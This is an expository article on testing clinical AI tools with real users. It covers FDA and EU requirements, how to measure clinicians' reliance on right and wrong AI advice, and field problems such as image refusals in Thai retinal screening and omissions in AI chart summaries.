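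Neither approach tests whether problems fade with use. *An extended protocol for usability validation of medical devices* (Schmettow, Schnittker and Schraagen, 2017) adds repeated sessions to FDA's protocol. Twenty-five health professionals used both a new syringe pump and an existing one, and the researchers measured how far each person strayed from the correct sequence of steps. The two designs differed strongly, and so did the amount people improved with practice. Repeated sessions would let a team see its tool novices become tool experts within one study, although a few sessions can't reproduce months of daily work.

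### What a manufacturer has to submit in the United States

FDA finalized its human factors guidance in 2016 and revised it on 3 August 2026, keeping the title *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). According to Research Collective's *Revised human factors guidance* (2026), the revision updated the definitions, shortened the section on documentation and deleted an outline for reports. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) concludes that the revision does not fundamentally change what FDA expects of validation testing.

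A companion guidance, in force since 1 August 2026, covers how much of this work a manufacturer has to send to FDA. Agency staff explained it in a public briefing, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). There are three categories:

- **Category 1** covers changes that don't affect how people use the device. The manufacturer sends a conclusion and a short summary.
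- **Category 2** covers devices without critical tasks, and devices whose simple or familiar design makes a new test unnecessary. The manufacturer explains why it is not submitting one.
- **Category 3** covers the remaining cases, such as a drug pump that gets a touchscreen with new menus. The manufacturer sends a full report with the results of a validation test.

The categories determine what the manufacturer submits and have no bearing on how it should design a test.

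One of FDA's examples of Category 1 is AI software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. The manufacturer improves the algorithm but doesn't change the screen, the users or the labeling, so the software needs no new user test. That is sensible for a small improvement. But an algorithm that finds more lesions may also flag more often or make errors in different places, and doctors may respond to it differently. An evaluation limited to the interface would miss a change in how doctors respond.

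Some decision-support software is not a medical device under US law. Congress exempted it in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four criteria, two of which matter most for the tools discussed here. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) summarizes, the software must not be intended to analyze a medical image, so the breathing-tube reader doesn't qualify. It must also be intended to let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes that criterion in full.

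FDA's January 2026 guidance is looser than the 2022 version it replaced. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment.

The requirement that users can review the basis for a recommendation is a legal test of what the developer intends. In a live session, observers can check whether users are able to do this by recording how many open the evidence behind a recommendation and whether they can then explain it. A developer whose software qualifies for the exemption doesn't have to run such a session, because the device rules, including the 15 users per group, don't apply. Language-model assistants that only advise doctors and show their sources are the most likely to benefit from the exemption.

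### European rules

Manufacturers also have to prove usability to sell a device in the European Union. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires them to reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible and to take account of the intended users' knowledge, experience, education and training. It doesn't set a number of participants, so manufacturers usually follow IEC 62366. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and decide not to follow it. Live sessions are well suited to testing this, whereas accuracy figures could hardly show what users understand and do.

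### What DECIDE-AI asks researchers to report

Regulators see a manufacturer's tests, but clinicians and other researchers depend on what appears in journals. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is the reporting guideline for early clinical studies. Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 20 stakeholder groups, according to the review *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. The guideline covers an AI system's usefulness in care, its safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Its checklist has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, according to *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*

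Several of the 17 items concern users. Researchers should describe how they recruited the users and trained them on the system, and what experience the users had. They should report how much the users were exposed to the system, whether they used it as planned, how often they agreed with it, and why they departed from its advice. They should also report errors by the software or its users, and any harm that could have resulted. Usability should be evaluated by a recognized method, and the report should include how users' performance changed with practice. A study that followed the whole list would show whether the participants were novices or experts, and in which sense.

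Different guidelines apply once a tool reaches a randomized trial. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, SPIRIT-AI covers the trial's protocol and CONSORT-AI covers its final report, including the skills that users need and an analysis of cases where the AI was wrong.

Early studies have reported little of this. Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, looked for studies that tested AI tools in real care, against a control group, on adults whose lungs were failing. Only six of 5,987 search results qualified. Most of the tools predicted when a patient could come off a ventilator, and three of the six studies found a significant benefit for patients.

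The six studies reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 items. None reported whether the software or its users had made errors. Two evaluated usability, one of them through a survey of physicians that followed no recognized method. Only a quarter of the physicians surveyed said they used the tool regularly, and another quarter seldom did. Without usage figures, readers can't tell whether a tool that failed to help had a poor model or hardly any users.

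Only one study described its users. It tested a decision aid for people, often relatives, who make decisions for patients too ill to decide for themselves. For the other five tools, readers can't tell whether the clinicians were new residents or experienced consultants.

The median is low partly because three of the six studies appeared between 2012 and 2019, before the guideline existed, and two more came out in 2022, the year it was published. Gupta and colleagues also excluded studies in simulated settings, where developers do much of their usability testing. Even so, their results cover more than a decade of research on a common and deadly condition, and a hospital choosing among these tools would find almost nothing about how well clinicians like its own had done with them.

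## How novices and experts use the same AI advice

DECIDE-AI asks researchers to report how often users agreed with an AI system, but agreement helps a patient only when the system is right. Suppose the breathing-tube reader wrongly reports that a tube is well placed, and a doctor understands the message at once and moves on. An observer would find no usability problem, because nothing stopped, frustrated or confused the doctor, who might also give the tool a high score on a usability questionnaire. But the tube is still in the wrong place, and a clearer screen would only have helped the doctor accept the error faster.

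Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Users can also over-rely on a tool by assuming that nothing is wrong when it flags nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how much harm it does in a clinic.

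### An answer before the advice and an answer after it

To measure reliance, a team records the advice and the user's answers before and after seeing it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026), a review, recommends keeping this record and checking it for changes from right to wrong as well as for corrections. The session has to include some wrong advice, as does any live session with an AI tool.

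The team then calculates two shares. Schemmer and colleagues defined them in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. In words, they are:

"Right advice adopted" is the share of cases in which the user switched to the right answer, counting only cases where the user was wrong at first and the advice was right.

Of the cases where the user was right and the advice was wrong, "wrong advice resisted" is the share in which the user kept the right answer.

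Researchers call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. An ideal user would score 100 percent on both. The formulas leave out cases where the user's first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong, because the advice gave the user no reason to change.

Say that a junior doctor and a consultant each judge 20 X-rays with the breathing-tube reader, which is right on 14 of them:

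| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Junior doctor | Consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 1 |
| Right | Right | Right | 6 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 1 |

The junior doctor adopted correct advice in 7 of 8 cases and resisted wrong advice in 1 of 4. The consultant adopted correct advice in 1 of 3 cases and resisted wrong advice in 4 of 5. The junior doctor's correct answers rose from 10 to 14. The consultant had 16 correct answers both times, having corrected one mistake and made a new one.

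A log of the final answers would show that the junior doctor agreed with the reader on 18 X-rays, but not that the doctor had already reached the same answer on eight of them.

Asking users for a first answer has the drawback of making them commit themselves, whereas many hospital tools show the image and the flag together. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviews 45 studies, including one in which clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation before assessing the patient. A team can test a tool with the advice shown from the start by giving users some cases with the AI and some without, but it can't then tell which answers the advice changed.

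Researchers also use different names for the same behavior. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares several naming schemes. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. A test report should therefore give the formula for each reliance measure as well as its name.

When users capture the image themselves, the quality of the AI's advice can depend on the user. The thyroid review describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI that assesses thyroid lumps. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40 percent with some operators to 100 percent with others. The operators' own biopsy recommendations were right 69.8 percent of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2 percent afterwards. In a test like this, the team has to record the advice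 each user received.

### Sixteen clinicians and a risk predictor

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* compares cases with and without AICare. The tool draws a patient's predicted risk as a curve over successive visits and lists the measurements that contributed most to it. A language model writes a short summary with advice, and another screen compares the patient with others.

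Each of the 16 clinicians spent 60 to 75 minutes with a researcher in a quiet office. They assessed ten real, anonymized cases from their own specialty, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the patient's record. Nine clinicians began with AICare and seven with the plain summary. The kidney specialists and their colleagues judged the risk that a dialysis patient would die within a year, and the obstetricians judged the risk of a premature birth. For each case, they chose one of four risk bands and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers included cases that the model got wrong and told the clinicians that it could make mistakes.

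| Measure | Without AICare | With AICare | Clinicians measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 16 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 16 |
| Correct assessments | 62.5% | 72.5% | 8 |
| Seconds per case | 113 | 118 | 12 |

The changes in workload and confidence were statistically significant, while those in accuracy and time were not. The AICare researchers conclude that the tool reduced workload without compromising accuracy, but their sample is too small to establish that. They measured accuracy only for the eight clinicians at one hospital, who together made 40 assessments in each condition. The clinicians got 25 right without the tool and 29 with it. The five seniors went from 14 to 20 correct out of 25, and the three juniors went from 11 to 9 out of 15. Two or three cases could reverse the juniors' result.

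Higher confidence is welcome only if users have become more accurate or better at recognizing when they are right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 percent when it did not. They tended to feel more confident with the AI, whether or not its suggestion was correct.

The AICare researchers also had usable screen recordings for nine seniors and three juniors. The seniors pointed at individual visits on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the juniors, and moved between the patient's history and current values about four times as often. Both differences were statistically significant. The seniors took 132 seconds per case with AICare and 114 without it, while the juniors took 75 seconds with it and 111 without, but these time differences could be due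 to chance. The researchers drew partly on these recordings to conclude that seniors test the model's logic while juniors build on its summary.

This conclusion is doubtful for two reasons. A user who holds the mouse pointer over a chart may be checking the model or may be unable to read the chart, which several participants called messy or overwhelming. It is also unclear who the juniors were. The paper defines them as clinicians with up to five years of experience, but its participant list has only one at the regional hospital, while its results include three. The numbers match if the researchers also counted the hospital's two nurses as juniors, although each had 11 to 15 years of experience. In that case, the recordings compare nine doctors with one resident and two nurses, and the difference may reflect their jobs more than their experience.

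The average usability score was 72 out of 100 among eight participants at the regional hospital in Xuzhou. At a leading national hospital in Beijing, it was 56 among five participants in nephrology and 55 among three in obstetrics. Four of the five nephrology participants were students or early trainees, and the obstetricians used a different model that was less accurate in testing. It is therefore unclear whether the hospital, the specialty, the users' experience or the model caused the difference in scores.

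Interviews of 10 to 15 minutes with nine participants help explain the higher confidence, though people cannot always report what influenced a decision. One chief physician used AICare to check whether her reasoning agreed with the data. Another doctor, who usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, said the model's emphasis on sodium and a hormone had widened her thinking. But participants lost trust quickly when they could see that AICare's reasoning was wrong. In one case, the written summary mentioned digestive disease although the patient's record had a zero for it.

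The researchers warn that juniors might accept AICare's output without checking it. They could not test this with their study design, because nobody recorded an answer before seeing the advice.

### Forty-six physicians and a language model that cites its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded physicians' answers before showing them AI advice. They built CORA, a system in which a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from dermatology guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own.

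Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, the physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted right advice and resisted wrong advice at almost the same rate, but both rates depended heavily on whether they thought a cited passage supported CORA's answer:

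| Physician's view of the citations | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No passage supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

A passage can appear to support a wrong answer when it discusses the right disease or drug but lacks the fact that would settle the question. Doctors and regulators often treat citations as a safeguard because clinicians can use them to check the answer. But in this study, the physicians who checked and were satisfied gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

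The physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because they had already changed their minds. Chanda and colleagues did not deliberately vary the quality of the citations, and the figures for wrong advice are based on only 48 decisions. A follow-up could show different users the same wrong answer with a persuasive passage, an irrelevant one or none.

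Some of the rise in accuracy may also come from thinking about each question twice, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. The physicians were not treating patients, and they did not know the names of the sources, which might have made them more or less trusting.

Physicians at every level of experience improved, but Chanda and colleagues do not report the two shares separately by experience. Only three participants were still residents, while 33 had finished residency at least four years earlier. The study is therefore strong evidence that experienced physicians can over-rely on a language model, but we can learn little from it about how they differ from novices.

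### Ten clinicians and the explanations they received

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* shows how much individuals can differ. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head, in three stages at least a day apart with 65 images in each stage. They worked without AI in stage 1, saw a model's estimate in stage 2, and saw its estimate and an explanation in stage 3. The explanation marked parts of the image that resembled parts of the model's training images.

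Age estimates are rarely exactly right, so the Oxford researchers asked whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first one, rather than whether it was right. If it was closer, the clinician should have moved toward it. Suppose the fetus is 27 weeks old, the clinician first says 24 and the model says 28. A clinician who moves to 26 relies on the model appropriately, and one who stays at 24 under-relies on it. If the model had said 20, any move toward it would be over-reliance.

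The researchers also measured how far clinicians moved, using a figure called the weight of advice:

(first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate).

In the example, it is (24 − 26) ÷ (24 − 28) = 0.5, so the clinician moved halfway to the model's estimate. A value of 0 means the clinician did not move, and 1 means they adopted the model's estimate.

The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with explanations added. The model alone averaged an error of 9.4 days. The average weight of advice was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In stage 3, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, so these clinicians would mostly have done better by following the model more.

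Adding explanations reduced the error of six clinicians and increased that of four. The largest reduction was 7.1 days and the largest increase was 4.6 days. One clinician's final estimates matched the model's range 49 percent of the time without explanations and 98 percent with them. Another's agreement fell from 97 to 69 percent, and two clinicians agreed with the model every time, with and without explanations. Two clinicians' error grew by more than four days. One of them said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", while the other found them interesting.

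Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit, but with ten participants the researchers could have detected only a very strong link. Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, unlike in the earlier study of prescribing. But they said so afterwards, so a hospital could not use their answers to decide who should get explanations.

The participants were experienced in ultrasound but not in this task. Sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring it and are not trained to judge it by eye, which may be why experience made no visible difference. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

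### Wrong advice and specialists

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reported one of the earlier large experiments on expertise and wrong advice. The researchers recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases, with correct advice on six and wrong advice on two. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI.

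Wrong advice made both groups less accurate. Among the radiologists, 28 percent misdiagnosed both of the two cases with wrong advice and 28 percent diagnosed both correctly. Among the other physicians, 42 percent misdiagnosed both and 17 percent diagnosed both correctly. The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but this did not make their diagnoses more or less accurate.

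Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who got both cases wrong "susceptible", but their data are weak evidence that susceptibility is a personal trait. If every radiologist had an even chance of error on each of the two cases, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter both right, which is close to what happened. The researchers also showed the advice together with the X-ray, without first recording the physicians' own diagnoses. The less specialized physicians might have misdiagnosed some of the cases without advice, so the gap between the groups reflects both their skill and their reliance on the advice.

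Sánchez describes a later experiment that included more wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to win the readers' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, readers at all levels classified about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 percent for inexperienced readers, 25 percent for moderately experienced ones and 46 percent for very experienced ones. Real systems make errors far less often, and no patient was at risk, so the figures don't show how often radiologists would make these mistakes in practice.

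Training in AI does not necessarily prevent the problem either. Sánchez also reports a trial of 44 physicians who all had 20 hours of training in how AI works. They used a language model that gave some of them deliberately wrong suggestions, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

### Do novices over-rely and experts under-rely?

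Many researchers think novices accept too much AI advice and experts too little. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes this as a general pattern, although its own study counted people as experts if they considered themselves experts, regardless of credentials. The pattern also appears outside medicine. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people without tutoring experience followed an AI's suggestions about teaching more than experienced tutors did. The novices were more accurate overall but accepted more of the AI's mistakes, while the tutors sometimes rejected good suggestions.

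In medicine, there is fairly good evidence that novices over-rely on AI advice. Besides the experiments with chest X-rays and mammograms, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* cites one other study in which experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), the more senior residents had about 90 percent lower odds of being swayed by a misleading risk estimate. The researchers want a larger study to confirm that figure.

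Novices can also rely too little on the same tool. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) tested medical students and primary care physicians on diagnosing ear infections, with AI advice that was right 86 percent of the time. The students, followed by the least experienced physicians, were the most likely both to follow the AI when it was wrong and to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. This makes sense if novices have trouble telling good advice from bad. A warning to trust the AI less would lead them to follow less wrong advice but also to reject more correct advice.

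The evidence that experts rely too little on AI advice is weaker. In the review of 45 studies, only four of the 11 on clinicians' behavior found that experts followed AI advice less often than novices did. Specialists do accept help on hard cases. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez summarizes, may show that physicians in general rely too little on AI. Fifty physicians reasoned through difficult cases, scoring 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not record how the physicians responded to individual suggestions, so they may have rejected good advice or asked the model unhelpful questions.

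Under-reliance will harm patients more as models improve, and clinicians may not notice the improvement. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 physicians to rate various language models' analyses of clinical cases. The physicians' ratings rose with the models' scores on medical benchmarks, but more slowly at higher scores.

### Equal reliance can produce unequal gains

Researchers often infer over- or under-reliance from how much each group's accuracy improves. This can mislead, because the gain also depends on how often people are wrong to begin with. The change in a user's number of correct answers is

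(chances to adopt right advice × share adopted) − (chances to resist wrong advice × share not resisted).

In the table of 20 X-rays, the junior doctor had eight chances to adopt right advice and four to resist wrong advice, while the consultant had three and five. If both doctors adopt 65 percent of the right advice and resist 65 percent of the wrong advice, rates close to those of Chanda and colleagues' physicians, the junior doctor gains 8 × 0.65 − 4 × 0.35 = 3.8 correct answers and the consultant gains 3 × 0.65 − 5 × 0.35 = 0.2. Both doctors relied on the tool equally, though the consultant's small gain makes it look as if the consultant ignored it.

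This may explain why AI advice often helps experts less than novices. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), a study of stroke care, found that a language model raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60 to 85 percent among non-specialists and from 67 to 83 percent among junior specialists. Expert specialists improved less, probably because they had made fewer mistakes without the model. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up to Gaube and colleagues' experiment, found a similar limit on improvement among radiologists.

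The pattern is far from universal. Of the 17 studies in the review that compared gains in performance, nine found similar gains for experts and non-experts, six found larger gains for non-experts and two found larger gains for experts. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), an analysis of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, could not reliably compare junior with senior readers, because the studies defined "junior" differently and only one reported results for seniors.

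Circumstances may matter as much as experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found that clinicians were more likely to over-rely on AI when its explanation was very reassuring or time was short. A consultant on a busy night shift may therefore behave more like the junior doctor in the table than like the same consultant in a quiet office.

A team testing its own tool will have too few decisions to measure either share precisely. If six users each judge six cases and the advice is wrong on two of them, the team gets 12 decisions with wrong advice. If users' first answers are right about 70 percent of the time, only about eight of the 12 count toward the share resisted, and one decision moves that share by about 12 percentage points. Even Chanda and colleagues had only 48 such decisions out of 736. A small team can instead replay every switch from a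 right answer to a wrong one and ask the user what prompted it. If two novices and a consultant point to the same reassuring citation, the developers know what to change, even though they can't say how many clinicians it would mislead.

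## Problems that live use exposes and accuracy tests do not

Over-reliance begins when a clinician sees a tool's output and is convinced by it, but a tool can also fail before or after that point. The software may reject an image, fill in a form wrongly or leave a fact out of a summary, and doctors may stop opening good advice. Researchers have documented each of these failures by watching, questioning or logging clinicians who used a working tool. Accuracy tests on stored cases would have revealed little or nothing about them.

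### Photographs the system refused

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught early. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google had developed a system that detects signs of this damage with more than 90 percent accuracy and can, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

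*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when Thai nurses used the system. Emma Beede, a user experience researcher at Google, describes the fieldwork in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020). Over eight months, the team regularly visited 11 clinics in two provinces, where they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. At the same time, Google tested the system's accuracy on patients at the same clinics.

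The nurses hoped the system would help them in ways that no accuracy figure would measure. Some wanted to learn from it how to grade the photographs themselves. Others wanted evidence to show senior doctors who dismissed their readings. One nurse told Beede and colleagues, "They don't believe us."

In practice, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse any image below a certain standard, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient whose image failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image, and sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. The system also had to upload every image, and several clinics had slow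 internet connections. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

Google had already tested the algorithm on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening program, but all of them were gradable, meaning good enough to read, so the test measured only how well the algorithm read images it accepted. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the system refuses the images of one patient in five, and it detects 90 percent of the disease in the rest. If refusals are equally common among sick and healthy patients, the system finds 72 of the 100 on the day. The 20 sick patients whose images it refused can be diagnosed only if they make the second journey.

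A tester could have estimated the refusal rate in advance by including bad photographs in the stored set, but this would not have shown why the photographs were bad or that nurses would try to edit them.

Refusing a poor image can be the right decision, because a blurred or dark area can hide signs of disease. Lowering the image standard might have made the system miss more cases. The team instead had eye specialists review the refused images together with the patients' records, so that only patients who needed a referral had to travel. Beede also reports that the system let nurses identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner.

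Google has continued with the system. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a prospective study, which follows new patients as they arrive, at nine Thai primary care sites. The system performed about as well as retina specialists across 7,651 patients. The study excluded people if staff could not photograph their eyes. A commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, points out that some expected advantages remain unproven, such as patients being more likely to follow up a referral when they get a result on the spot.

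Google later gave three partner companies the job of getting local approvals and bringing the model into clinics in India and Thailand. In February 2025, *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy* (Wang, 2025) announced a plan for about a million free screenings in poorer Thai communities over ten years. There appears to be no published figure for how many photographs the system now refuses there.

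### Report items that users had to correct

A British team found a different problem with software that fills in pathology reports. The software reads images of stained tissue from the two most common skin cancers, enters the required measurements and findings in the report, and marks the relevant places on the images. The pathologist confirms or corrects each item. For *Formative Usability Testing of Artificial Intelligence in Pathology*, Alvarado, Magee and colleagues (2025) recruited nine consultant and three trainee pathologists from seven hospitals. After a demonstration, each completed a report on the same case while thinking aloud, then gave a short interview.

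The software had measured the distance to the side edge of the biopsy on an image that contained no cancer. The pathologists quickly noticed the error, but correcting it took longer than making the measurement themselves. They normally judge the border by eye and draw one line, but the software required them to extend the border first. One called this a step "for the sake of the algorithm".

The software also reported that the cancer had not spread around the nerves. The pathologists wanted to verify this, but many of the places it had marked for them to check were not nerves. One said that clicking through all the marks would mean examining areas they would never normally look at twice. Many searched the images themselves instead.

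An accuracy test would have recorded the measurement as one wrong item in the report, but not the time needed to notice the error, reject the entry and draw the line again. Suppose a correct entry saves a pathologist 15 seconds and a wrong one adds 45. Software with 75 percent accuracy would then save no time, because each wrong entry would cancel the savings from three correct ones. Experts benefit less, since they would have finished the item quickly anyway. One pathologist expected to need no more than five minutes for the case, and complained that the software made a simple task difficult for an experienced user.

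Other problems came from the interface. Users had to click a cross to confirm an entry, which one user took to mean "delete". The software sometimes replaced what a pathologist had typed with its own original entry, which could put a wrong finding into a patient's report after the pathologist had corrected it.

Alvarado and colleagues also wanted to know whether pathologists would accept pre-filled reports in principle, but they could not really tell because the participants talked about the errors in front of them. Everyone liked having the images and the report in one program, but nobody had seen the software perform well on a whole case. A second case with correct entries would have helped separate dislike of the idea from dislike of the errors. From an accuracy test beforehand, the team could have learned which cases to choose, or that the software was not ready for this question. The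 team reports no completion times, so the evidence that the software slowed people down comes from what participants said and observers saw.

Doctors can find an AI-drafted note useful even when they have to correct it. *Ambient scribe in general practice* describes family doctors who used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. They had to adjust nearly every draft, and almost all the doctors typed the physical examination section themselves because the software got it wrong. They still found it convenient to have most of the text already written.

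### Facts missing from a summary

A missing fact is harder to notice than a wrong measurement, which a pathologist can see on the screen. Hospital records are often so long that doctors use a language model to summarize them. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated one such assistant, Epic's IP Insights, in a group of seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the assistant produced 706 summaries and used an average of 5.8 percent of the available notes for each.

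The researchers built an automatic checker that split each summary into single facts and looked for hallucinations, or details the model had invented. It flagged 11.79 percent of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 facts in an average summary. The checker agreed with physicians on 96.95 percent of facts, but the team tested this on only five summaries, so the true rate could be a few points higher or lower.

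A hallucination rate doesn't measure omissions, because the checker starts from the facts in the summary. To measure what is missing, someone has to read the record first and list what a good summary should contain. The 5.8 percent figure is a rough substitute. Yesil Science calls it cherry-picking, but hospital notes repeat each other so much that a summary could ignore most of them without losing anything important.

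Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, provide more direct evidence. In 2024, ten physicians in San Diego tried another Epic summarizer, intended for clinics and emergency departments, on recent patients' records. Of their comments on 147 summaries, 46 reported missing information and only five reported invented or wrong information. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the software had used. In one potentially harmful error, the summary called a narrowed heart valve moderate when the notes described it as severe.

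Some omissions occurred because the tool, which ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4, could handle only 8,192 tokens, the units in which a language model measures text. One physician found that this limited the summary to two notes. Current models accept far more text, but a larger limit would not have prevented the omission of the kidney patient's transplant assessment, which was already in the model's input.

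The physicians probably missed some omissions, since they could report one only if they knew the patient or checked the notes. Simple ratings revealed even fewer. The software asked for a positive or negative verdict on each summary, and the physicians marked 133 of 208 as positive, including some with serious criticism in the written comments.

IP Insights shows the same gap between ease of use and reliability. In the seven hospitals, 97.8 percent of the clinicians surveyed found it easy to use, but only 45.9 percent felt comfortable relying on it with little checking. A session in which a doctor reads the summary, understands it and moves on would look like a success whether or not the summary was accurate.

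To test how users handle omissions, a team can choose a record with one fact that should change the decision, save a summary that leaves the fact out, and give the user both the summary and the full record. Observers then note whether the user opens the record before deciding. The team has to save the summary because the assistant rarely produces the same one twice. In one study, only 37.9 percent of 385 pairs of summaries generated from the same request had the same meaning.

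### High ratings for output that nobody used

Some researchers ask clinicians to rate an AI's stored output and report the result as evidence of usability. *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment* (Long, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested a language-model system on 74 stored cases of hip disease. Five consultant and ten trainee orthopedic doctors assessed the same cases. The system diagnosed 85.1 percent of them correctly, compared with 94.6 percent for the consultants and 73.5 percent for the trainees. The format of its reports had a mean acceptability rating of 4.60 out of 5.

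The standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings varied, was 0.49, as it would be if 60 percent of the ratings were fives and 40 percent were fours. If nearly everyone chose one of the top two marks, developers can learn almost nothing from the ratings about what to change. The doctors had not used the system to make a decision, so they could not have run into a refused image or an entry that was hard to correct. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how doctors and the system work together.

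The ratings also did not reveal the system's main weakness, which the accuracy test found. The system was right in 34 of 36 easy cases and 23 of 25 moderate ones, but in only 6 of 13 complex ones. Doctors are most likely to want help with complex cases, and a clear, well-organized report could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

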